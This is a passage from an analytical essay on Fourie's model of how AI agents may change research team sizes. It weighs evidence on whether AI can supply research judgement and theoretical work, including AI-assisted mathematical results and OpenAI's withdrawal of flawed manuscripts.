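The peak comes when AI does a share (β − r) / (β(1 − r)) of the tasks, which is 93% here. If more than about 7% of the tasks will always need a person, the team never reaches the peak and instead grows towards a limit.

In the bottom row, one person with good judgement runs a whole laboratory, as believers in small teams have hoped. Output is proportional to that person's judgement, so an exceptional leader is worth a great deal. But the laboratory now does 316 times as much execution at a tenth of the cost per unit, so it spends 32 times as much as when it had ten helpers. Fourie's lone researcher has no staff but a very large compute bill. With a fixed budget, the team shrinks from the start, but the laboratory also does far less.

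Fourie dates the peak by assuming that AI will handle more research tasks as it completes longer software tasks, as measured by METR. For a team whose work AI could do completely, the median forecast is early 2027, or mid-2028 if researchers take six months to two years to adopt the tools and publish the results. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100%, there is only about an even chance of any peak. Fourie expects the peak to appear first in fields such as number theory and theoretical computer science, where almost none of the work is physical.

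Fourie has not yet found any growth or decline in team size that he can trace to AI. He followed 2,279 lead researchers and their 36,186 preprints up to the end of 2025. Within each field, he compared researchers whose work was more physical, and so less exposed to AI, with those whose work was less physical. He detected no difference in how the number of authors on their papers changed. He argues that the model predicts this for a period when few researchers used agents. That is fair, but it means the model has not yet been tested against data that could have contradicted it.

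The rapid hiring at frontier laboratories is consistent with the rising part of the curve, though their growing revenue could also explain it. The model also leaves out competition. A large company can employ many leaders, each with a full set of agents, and Fourie doesn't ask whether one of these leaders working alone would make a discovery before the company did.

### Volume, talent or theory?

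A small group that uses AI agents as staff can clearly get more work done, but it still needs good judgement and the right idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research, and agents have so far helped most with engineering.

The evidence on talent is mixed. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

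But this seems to be changing quickly. The same OpenAI researchers said that Codex had helped produce key insights into the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in the series. One had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. If agents acquire good research taste, anyone who can pay for them will have access to it, and a small group of exceptional people will lose much of its advantage.

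Mathematics offers the best evidence on whether AI can do theoretical work. In January 2026 an AI system produced a computer-checked solution to problem 728 on a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, and Fourie notes that a public record now lists dozens of open problems that AI has fully solved. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude in November, shows that AI can contribute to much deeper results. So agents can produce original theoretical work, at least when someone has stated the problem.

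AI systems can also produce mistakes faster than people can find them. The day after OpenAI released its large collection of mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. Mathematicians could find such errors by following the proofs, many of which OpenAI had supplied in computer-checkable form, but a wrong theory of intelligence might be much harder to catch.

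A theory of intelligence also has no agreed statement to prove, so someone has to decide what the theory should explain and which quantities matter before an AI agent can work on it. Parts of the job are closer to ordinary mathematics, such as deriving how training settings should change with a model's size, or predicting a scaling exponent that researchers can then measure. A small group that asks good questions of this kind can now get mathematical help it could never have hired.

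Agents could also search for the learning algorithm that Byrnes thinks is missing by inventing candidates and training each on a toy problem. If the right algorithm does clearly better than the others on a few chips, ten people could test thousands of candidates and might find it. But if most of its advantage appears only at scale, as with the largest past improvements, the agents would need a large cluster to recognise it.
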